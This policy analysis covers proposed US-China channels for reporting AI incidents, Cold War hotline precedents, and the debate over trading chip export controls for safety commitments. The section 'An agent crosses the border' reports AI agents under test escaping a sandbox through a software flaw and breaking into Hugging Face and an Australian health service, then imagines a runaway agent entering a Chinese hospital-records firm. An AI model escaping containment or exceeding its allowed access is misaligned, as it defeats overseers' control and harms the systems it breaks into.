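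In a separate effort, the two militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", and their working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times (2026). The Chinese account of that meeting does not mention AI.

### Who would run the line

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has published two proposals for US-China communication on AI incidents. Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a narrow line for urgent notices. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing body that would also agree on definitions and review accidents. In China, Xiao proposes emergency contact points and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a military hotline, according to the Reuters article *US, China security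 experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026).

| Design | Scope | Hosts | When to use it | Routine contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elmgren and Koh | Malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties, misuse by non-state actors | State Department with CAISI; Chinese Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration | A sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | Regular exchanges outside emergencies |
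| Godek and Elmgren | Risks, incidents and each country's own rules | A coordinating group with civilian, military and industry subgroups | The two sides would work out procedures together | Standing meetings |
| Jiang | Military AI, especially automated cyber exchanges | The two militaries | An unusual operation that the other side could take for an attack | Not specified |
| Xiao | Major accidents, unexpected model behaviour, cyber events and software flaws | Contact points in the relevant agencies | Not specified | Contact points could grow into a formal crisis mechanism |

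Elmgren and Koh would make notices voluntary and limit them to technical facts. They suggest a standard form based on existing ones, such as the reporting framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Jiang's hotline would let a government explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

The designs differ most on whether soldiers or civilians should run the line. Elmgren and Koh want civilians because political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts first. But the most dangerous accident might reach a military network. Al-Sayed notes that nuclear command systems are entangled with others, and that the 2022 American nuclear policy allows a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks. Godek and Elmgren's mixed structure covers both cases but requires more agencies to coordinate.

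In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The institute also runs CATALINK, a project to build a communications system that would keep working in a conflict.

### How earlier lines fared in bad times

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments opened a hotline the following August. It used teleprinters because written messages leave time to translate and think. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards the Liberty, an American spy ship that Israeli forces had just attacked. Otherwise, Soviet commanders might have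 thought the United States was entering the war.

Getting governments to admit mistakes was harder. Under a 1971 agreement, Washington and Moscow must tell each other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and start a war. They must also report signs of interference with their missile warning systems if it could start a war. In November 1979 a training programme on American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack. Brezhnev sent Carter a worried message five days later, and Washington's reply called the message inaccurate and unacceptable. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported American missiles, and Moscow kept the false alarm secret for years.

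The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 produced a similar duty to report. Swedish technicians detected the radiation two days after the explosion, before Moscow had announced anything. Five months later governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify any state its accident may affect. The notice must include the time, place and nature of the accident, its likely cause and how it may develop. Both China and the United States belong to the convention. But a duty to report is weak when other countries cannot prove what happened. In autumn 2017 a cloud of radioactive ruthenium drifted over Europe, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied any accident there.

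The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement worked better because it dealt with events both navies could see. It banned mock attacks on the other side's ships, and naval officers met every year to go through complaints, mostly out of public view. The navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, though the 1985 session was delayed because a Soviet sentry had killed an American officer in East Germany. The agreement could not stop deliberate acts, and in February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right to sail there.

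In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, which send short messages in a fixed format at any hour. Most are routine notices under arms control treaties, so staff on both sides get constant practice. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the link to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. After suspending the New START treaty in 2023, Russia stopped sending the notices that the treaty required but promised to keep announcing missile launches.

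Al-Sayed considers the centres a useful model with one serious flaw. Governments owned the missiles they reported on, whereas companies own the AI models, so a government can only pass on what a company has told it. She argues that the line would be pointless unless governments regulated the AI companies.

American calls to Beijing have often gone unanswered. According to Elmgren and Koh, nobody answered the presidential hotline after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. A military telephone link, which requires 48 hours' notice, went unused during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Baptista and Chen cite Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University as saying that Chinese officials will not talk to Americans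 until the top leadership has chosen a response, which can take days.

This record suggests that written notices are a better choice than phone calls, because officials in Beijing can read a notice without having to decide what to say, as they would on a call.

The closest working model for the AI channel is the 1998 maritime agreement between the American and Chinese militaries, which Godek and Elmgren used as their template. The two sides mostly use it for consultation, and they did not add rules of behaviour for encounters between ships and aircraft until 2014. China failed to appear at a session in December 2020 and cancelled the talks in August 2022 over Taiwan. The talks resumed in April 2024.

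Trade disputes have not had the same effect. A working group met in Shanghai on 2 and 3 April 2025, as Trump announced his 34% tariff on Chinese goods. The annual session and a working group met there again from 18 to 20 November 2026, the week the remote access rule took effect, and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). An AI line built the same way might still go silent in a crisis over Taiwan, when both sides would need it most.

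### An agent crosses the border

Both governments can plan around a recent accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. According to the company's technical report, agents running on the models began to communicate through an internal software store, escaped through a previously unknown flaw in it, and broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve the test. OpenAI describes their actions as unintended.

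Hugging Face disclosed an unusually automated attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were responsible. Between those dates, Hugging Face knew far less about the attack than OpenAI did. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew where the attack came from. The immediate damage was limited.

Because both companies are American, no government had to warn another. But in June an OpenAI model had already entered closed parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also disclosed break-ins by its models during testing.

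Suppose an American laboratory's agent escapes in the same way and enters a Chinese company that stores hospital records.

1. The Chinese company notices a fast, automated intruder coming from American addresses. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious incidents within hours, so the Cyberspace Administration probably learns of it the same day.
2. The laboratory notices odd behaviour in its own systems and stops the agent. It may need days of reading logs to find out where the agent went.
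3. The laboratory decides whether to tell Washington. Al-Sayed notes that some of this year's break-ins came to light only because companies reported them.
4. An American official judges whether the event counts as an incident, has the notice translated and sends it.
5. A Chinese duty officer passes it to technical staff, who compare its times and addresses with the hospital company's logs. If they match, the company can remove what the agent left behind.
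6. Specialists from both countries meet later to work out what went wrong.

If steps 2 to 4 took five days, as long as the gap between the two July announcements, Beijing would spend most of that time with evidence of an American break-in and no explanation. The Chinese side therefore needs a way to ask first. The 1971 agreement let either government request information about an unexplained event.

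This accident might not qualify under Elmgren and Koh's definition, because a break-in with limited damage does not call for a large-scale response. The 1971 test, which is whether the other government might mistake the event for something worse, would fit it better. Elmgren and Koh would also keep clearly hostile, state-attributed acts off the line. But Beijing may already suspect an attack, so the line should stay open until both sides have looked at the evidence.

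An attacker could also hack a hospital deliberately and then blame a runaway agent. Logs that match the victim's would not expose the lie, because the attacker has accurate logs too. An early notice is more convincing, since a spy gains little by reporting a break-in that the victim has not yet found. Detailed records of the agent's reasoning and commands would also help, though a capable state could forge them.

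Some dangerous errors don't fit this pattern. The American analyst's chatbot that mistook a Chinese ship's cargo for nuclear material never entered a Chinese system. To report the error to China, the United States would have had to admit how close its forces had come to acting on it. Civilian agencies would be unlikely to share that over a technical line, and the military memorandum might not cover it either.

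### What a notice gives away

An AI notice would probably need to contain facts like those listed in the Chernobyl convention. Each item helps the victim, but most also reveal something about the sender.

| Item | Use to the victim | What the sender reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Times and network addresses | Picking the agent's activity out of the logs | The data centre, and perhaps the chips inside it |
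| How the agent got in | Closing the hole | How well the model hacks, and a flaw that others may not have fixed |
| Whether copies are still running | Deciding whether to disconnect systems | How well the laboratory controls its agents |
| Data the agent copied | Warning the people affected | Grounds for a lawsuit or prosecution |
| Which model it was | Spotting other copies | The existence of an unreleased model |

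Chip controls make the first item the most dangerous for a Chinese laboratory. Suppose its agent escapes from a rented data centre in Malaysia and enters an American company's systems. The company needs the agent's addresses, but American investigators could also use them to find the data centre and check whose chips it uses. If the data centre exceeds the threshold in the November rule without a licence, it could lose future chip supplies. BIS might also add the laboratory to the Entity List. The laboratory, the data centre's owner and whoever exported the chips would all have a reason to hide the accident.

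Beijing might not want to report it either, because an honest notice could expose a supply of computing power that took Chinese companies years to arrange. But if Beijing says nothing, American investigators might find the agent on their own and treat it as a Chinese attack.

American laboratories have different worries. Trump has named the Justice Department as his guardrail on AI, so a company that reports a break-in to Washington may be giving evidence to prosecutors. The notice would then go to Beijing, which could blacklist the company or use the break-in to justify banning its products. Xiao reports a roughly similar case, in which Alibaba banned Claude internally after a Chinese vulnerability database described a backdoor in it.

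Details of an unfixed flaw are also useful to spies. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and Microsoft has suggested that this helps state hackers. An American official might therefore leave the flaw out of a notice until the product's maker had fixed it, which would protect other users but leave the Chinese victim exposed for longer.

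The same fears make the channel's record hard to interpret. If it carries no messages for a year, outsiders will not know whether companies had no serious incidents or hid them.

### Making it safer to report

The easiest remedy is to leave unnecessary facts off the form. A victim does not need to know what chips the agent ran on, and seldom needs the name of an unreleased model. But the victim does need addresses, which can lead investigators to the chips.

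A stronger remedy would bar agencies from using a notice to punish the sender. American aviation offers a model. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots distrusted an agency that could suspend their licences. The following year the FAA handed the scheme to NASA, which removes names from the reports. The FAA generally does not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern a crime or an accident, and it waives the penalty for many unintended violations that pilots report within ten days. A 2022 law on cyber incidents similarly protects companies from regulators who learn of an incident only through the company's own report.

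To protect those who report AI incidents, BIS could promise not to use a notice, or anything it learned from the notice, to refuse a licence or add a company to the Entity List. It could still act on evidence from elsewhere, so a smuggler could not gain immunity by reporting an accident. But BIS would have difficulty proving where its evidence came from. A Chinese laboratory that was listed three months after reporting would not believe that BIS had discovered its chips independently. Congress might also demand to see the notices, and a later administration could withdraw the promise.

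Which agency receives the notices affects how far people trust such a promise. Elmgren and Koh would give CAISI a supporting role because it knows the models and the laboratories. But CAISI shares a department with BIS, and the Treasury, which leads the talks, administers sanctions. Xiao notes that Bessent has floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies. The State Department is the most natural choice because it already runs the American risk reduction centre, but it too has a seat on the committee that decides Entity List additions. Whichever department received the notices, the government would therefore need written rules to keep them from officials who work on export controls and sanctions.

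Export law needs a smaller change. US controls on hacking-tool technology already exempt information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. That exemption may not be enough if the victim is on the Entity List, as Z.ai is. BIS could issue a rule permitting incident reports, as it did for technical standards work with Huawei in 2020, or the reporting laboratory could publish the information, which normally takes it outside the controls.

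Of these remedies, only the exemption for cyber incidents and the domestic reporting schemes exist today. Neither government has publicly offered to shield notices on the new channel from enforcement, and Elmgren and Koh do not recommend such a shield. Some company leaders have asked for incident reporting. Roytburg reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council in September for a global alert system, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared incident reporting. Both wanted rules that would also bind their competitors, and neither speech shows that their companies would send details of an accident to Beijing.

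If the channel opens this winter, Chinese laboratories will be deciding whether to send their first notices while BIS decides which overseas data centres may keep serving them. BIS could announce beforehand that it will not count a notice against any licence applicant. It would lose little evidence by promising this, since laboratories that expect punishment will not send notices anyway.

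## Should chip controls be traded for safety commitments?

A promise by BIS not to punish accident reports would be a small trade of chip policy for safety. Specialists have been arguing about a much larger trade since 6 May 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering AI talks. Chris McGuire and Anthropic want tighter chip controls alongside any talks. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby would consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. Two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, would keep chips out of the talks. The industry analyst Paul Triolo and several Chinese scholars think tighter controls will damage the talks.

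### Tighten the controls and talk

McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing uses AI talks to seek technology and will not accept real limits while it thinks it can catch up. He estimates that the American lead is eight months and would grow to 18 or 24 months if Washington closed the loopholes in its controls. He thinks Beijing would then fear American models enough to want limits on them and to accept limits on its own. It would also comply, he argues, because it would expect the superior American models to detect cheating.

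Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published during the May summit in Beijing, argues that when Chinese models are close behind, companies in both countries rush their releases and governments hesitate to regulate. It recommends a US lead of 12 to 24 months and says that safety talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead. Anthropic would profit from holding back its Chinese competitors, but McGuire, who does not sell models, reaches much the same conclusion.

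Bessent agrees in part. He told CNBC in May that the two governments would not be having the same discussions if China were far ahead. Domino Theory points out that he did not say what role export controls play in keeping the US lead.

Jeffrey Ding doubts that a large lead makes AI safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites Armstrong and colleagues' mathematical model of an AI race. The sentence he quotes is about the number of teams racing, but the model can also be used to examine how a lead affects safety.

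Each team has a fixed ability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the winner's care. A team gets 1 point for winning safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if its rival wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader takes care s, the follower can overtake by cutting its own care to just below s − d, which earns it about s − d points on average. Letting the leader win earns it s(1 − e). The leader can therefore raise s to d/e, but no higher, without giving the follower a reason to overtake. The follower's care settles at d/e − d.

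| Case | Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's care | Follower's care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before new controls | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Controls double the lead | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Controls double the lead and the enmity | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

In the second case, both teams are more careful, as Anthropic predicts. In the third, the leader is no safer than before and the follower takes hardly any care. The model includes only disasters caused by the winner, but a careless follower that publishes its AI models could also do a lot of harm. McGuire and his critics therefore disagree about whether controls increase the lead by more than they increase enmity, and nobody has measured how much they increase enmity.

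Chip controls also leave competition among American companies unchanged. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing. The lead would be shrinking if companies were using it to slow down and test.

The best evidence for Anthropic's argument is its own conduct in spring 2026. It held back Claude Mythos in April and released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards, nine weeks later. A company with a Chinese rival one month behind might not have waited. But China did not seem to relax. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared Mythos to an automatic Gatling gun and said China was "still sharpening our swords".

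Another problem with McGuire's plan is that it relies on the prospect of limits on American models to persuade Beijing to negotiate. Washington would have little reason to accept such limits if it were two years ahead. Cold War history partly supports him, since Moscow signed the 1963 test ban while well behind in long-range missiles. But Moscow agreed to freeze missile numbers only after it had caught up.

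### What tighter controls may cost the talks

Triolo objects that Anthropic does not explain how safety talks would survive the reaction to "sharper competitive denial". He thinks that publicly describing Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes will make technical exchanges harder. Cai Cuihong, as summarised by aisafetychina, sees a paradox, known in military competition as the security dilemma, in which each country seeks security through a technological lead and both become less secure.

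Xiao criticises both governments. Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks but treats China's best models as a strategic threat. Beijing asks for technical talks without politics but had not published an agenda for them when she wrote in September.

No official AI meeting is known to have fallen through because of a chip rule, and Beijing confirmed the new dialogue five days after Anthropic's paper appeared. Tighter controls are more likely to make delegates less candid than to end the talks. Singer wants American developers to advise their government on the talks, but Chinese delegates may say less if they know that one of the advisers has lobbied to slow China's AI industry. According to a column carried by Jewish World Review, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt at containment.

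Ding raises a more technical drawback of the controls. Future chips might be able to show how much computing a training run used, which would help to check compliance with an agreement. If the controls push China to rely on its own chips, Americans would have much less say in how those chips report computing use. Ding accepts that the controls may still be justified, but says their supporters should acknowledge this drawback.

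### Chips as a sweetener

Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in 2023. He changed his mind after a book tour in China, where he had about 30 conversations on AI in eight days and people kept bringing up safety unprompted. He admits this is a small sample. His Chinese translator also warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but acceleration.

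Mallaby told The Wire China that chip controls had left China only six months behind, so Washington should be willing to loosen or remove them as a "sweetener" for a safety pact with Beijing. Under the pact, both governments would review powerful models before release, much as regulators review medicines, and would bar companies from publishing the weights of dangerous ones. He argues that other countries would have to go along because none has a complete AI supply chain of its own. He would not lift the controls without getting something in return, and he is unsure that Beijing would agree.

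Others would sell chips without asking for safety commitments in return. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026) argues that strict controls may be ineffective and needlessly cut American suppliers out of the largest chip market. It assumed that AI progress had levelled off, but Anthropic announced Mythos six weeks later.

In a podcast debate with Mallaby, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, McGuire replied that six months is a misleading measure because the controls have more effect as models need more chips. He also said that the best open models are Chinese, so slowing China is a way to limit dangerous open models.

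McGuire also says that nobody could verify a safety agreement with China. That depends on what China promises.

| Chinese promise | What Washington could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Not to publish the weights of dangerous models | Whether the weights are online | Copies passed on privately |
| To test models before release | How the released model does on an agreed test | Skipped tests; unreleased models |
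| To report accidents | Accidents that reach American systems | Accidents inside China |
| To limit computing power per training run | Little, without inspectors or reporting chips | Most breaches |

Mallaby's main demand is therefore the easiest to check. Defining a dangerous model would be harder. He cites Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School, who objects that everyone knows what a nuclear weapon is, whereas the same AI model can be used for both harmless and harmful purposes.

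Washington might also ease chip controls in exchange for restrictions Beijing would impose anyway. Mallaby himself expects Beijing to restrict the release of models as capable as Mythos to protect its own networks. One Chinese chief executive told him he was not sure how long his company could keep publishing its weights. Mallaby responds that Beijing might restrict such models at home while tolerating their export, which would leave other countries exposed. His pact would also require a change in US policy, because the AI Action Plan encourages open models.

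### What kind of payment leaves leverage

Chips keep working long after sales stop, so selling them leaves Washington little leverage. McGuire pointed out on the podcast that Washington could cut Chinese companies off from American cloud services at once, although it would first have to identify their accounts.

Suppose China rents American computing power worth 6 points a year to Beijing, keeping its safety promises takes away 2 points a year, and Washington ends the deal if it detects a breach. With the weight of 0.6 used earlier for each later year, breaking the promises for a year saves Beijing 2 points and risks later net gains of 4 points a year, which are worth 1.5 × 4 = 6 points. By the condition for joined games, Beijing then gains nothing by cheating as long as Washington detects at least one breach in three.

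Now suppose China buys chips that keep working for two years after Washington detects a breach. During those years it still has the 6 points and no longer gives up the 2, so it gains 2 points a year. It then loses 4 points in every later year, so detection leaves it 2.16 − 1.92 = 0.24 points worse off in present terms. That is far less than the 2 points it saved by breaching, so even certain detection would not deter it. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a promise made in exchange for lasting chips needs much stronger verification than one made in exchange for rented time.

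Rented computing power would therefore be the better concession for Washington. BIS could provide it by granting short-term licences, with safety conditions, to the overseas data centres covered by the November rule. But Beijing values reliable supply. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supply chains that it considers unstable or insecure. Beijing will therefore offer less in return for access that Washington can easily withdraw.

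Beijing has its own reasons to doubt that Washington would keep a deal. Washington has changed direction on chip sales several times since April 2025, and McGuire calls the administration's policy incoherent. Congress could also undo a deal, as it did with Nixon's promise of lower tariffs for Moscow.

### What the H200 sales tested

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers if the US government received 25% of the revenue, according to FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank. The terms that the Bureau of Industry and Security set in January protected American customers' supply and let officials track who used the chips. The US government apparently asked for no commitments on the safety of the models those chips would train.

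By the May summit, the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, or up to about 750,000 in total. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents.

Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by 25 May, according to Fudan University. They were still not being delivered in mid-September, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Trump said China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop its own chips. FDD had reported in December that Chinese authorities planned to limit purchases and exclude the chips from subsidy programmes.

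The Fudan analysts think this account leaves out the American conditions. The chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which made Beijing worry about tampering and backdoors. Sharing revenue with Washington also looked like letting the United States profit from China's construction programme. Chinese companies had already supplied more than 41% of the AI accelerators shipped in their home market in 2025.

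Washington did not ask for safety commitments in return for the H200 sales, so the sales cannot show whether Beijing would trade such commitments for chips. They do show that the Chinese government placed little value on the H200 on those terms, and so would not have conceded much for it. Chinese companies feel differently, and Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chip supplies "huge, really huge". Under a chips-for-safety deal, Beijing would therefore make concessions for something that mainly benefits its companies and weakens its campaign for self-reliance.

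Beijing might pay more for chip-making machines, high-bandwidth memory or Nvidia's newest chips. These are also what Washington is least willing to sell.

### What Beijing asks for

Chips were much less prominent at the May 2026 summit than in the Geneva talks of 2024. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to Beijing feeling less need for relief from the controls as its own chip industry advances. Greer said chip controls were not a major topic. Trump first said the subject had not come up, then said it had.

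Beijing still had some interest in looser controls. They were among Xi's top requests for the September summit, and the foreign ministry responded to the November rule by accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security, according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, as saying China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls".

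These signs are compatible if Beijing cares more about preventing new restrictions than about buying the chips Washington approves. Chinese companies can do without the H200 partly because they rent better chips abroad, and the November rule threatens that supply. A pause in new controls may therefore be the most valuable thing Washington could offer. It would be easy to reverse, but it would delay the tightening that McGuire and Anthropic consider essential.

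Beijing has not publicly offered safety measures in return for chips. Chinese officials condemn the controls as unjustified, and offering concessions to have them removed would weaken that position. Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) interprets a June commentary in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, as setting conditions for cooperation. Cai's principle of reciprocity suggests that one likely condition is that China help write any rules it follows.

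### Keeping chips out of the talks

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says that Washington rejected a trade of chips for safety in 2024 and should reject one again. He wants narrow talks on the most extreme risks, beginning with how to test for them. He also reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that an Anthropic co-founder called similar to his company's.

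In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own sake and tells the other how it is doing so. He thinks a government that takes up safety only as a concession will do it badly, and he advises American officials to walk away if their counterparts only want to discuss chips. In his view, the two sides don't need to trust each other, because specialists can usually tell in conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk.

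Sheehan's argument is convincing for testing and accident reporting, where a reluctant laboratory can comply on paper without making a real effort. It is weaker for limits on publishing model weights, because keeping a model private works even if the company does it reluctantly. The Cold War also supports keeping chip controls separate from safety commitments, since arms agreements held while the technology embargo continued.

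Parallel action, however, produces only what each government already wants. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. If Beijing is content with that, talks about best practices may not change it. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough.

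### Smaller bargains

Some measures would reduce the damage chip controls do to safety work without selling China more chips.

One option is for BIS to create a licence exemption for safety research, so that American researchers could share unpublished test protocols and evaluation code with Chinese institutions, including those on the Entity List. Sheehan suggests that a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable is worth sharing even with an adversary. Nobody can estimate such percentages precisely, but officials could separate clear cases from doubtful ones. Singer would hold back specialised biological knowledge and the methods testers use to make models disclose sensitive data.

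The exemption could include a small allowance of rented computing power for safety tests. The November rule's threshold of about 760 H100s already leaves some room for this. An allowance of that size would hardly affect the AI race, and Washington could withdraw it if a laboratory misused it.

The two governments could also give each other notice of new rules. Months of warning would let buyers stockpile chips or minerals, but a few hours would at least give diplomats time to explain the rules. Xiao's proposal to avoid new restrictions just before a meeting would go further. If both governments had agreed not to announce any in the two weeks before a scheduled round or summit, BIS would have had to file the remote access rule a few days later. The delay would have made little difference, since existing data centres have until February to comply. Beijing would have to accept the same limit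 on its mineral controls, and the two governments would need to cap the number of meetings covered so that neither could block rules by scheduling more.

It is less clear who could make this promise for Washington. The Commerce Department could not make it alone, since other departments helped draft the November rule. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), citing CNN, describes divisions within the administration over chip sales and reports that Bessent had challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room that month. An agreement would probably need Trump's approval, and it could not stop Congress from passing a law.

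The two governments could also promise not to suspend the incident line. Neither would give up much, since threatening to suspend a new and unused line gives little leverage. The promise is compatible with every position on chips, because the line could stay open whether Washington tightened controls, as McGuire favors, or traded them, as Mallaby favors. Beijing would be most reluctant to make this promise for disputes over Taiwan, so one limited to trade and technology disputes would be easier to sign. Beijing has so far behaved as if it had already made that narrower promise.
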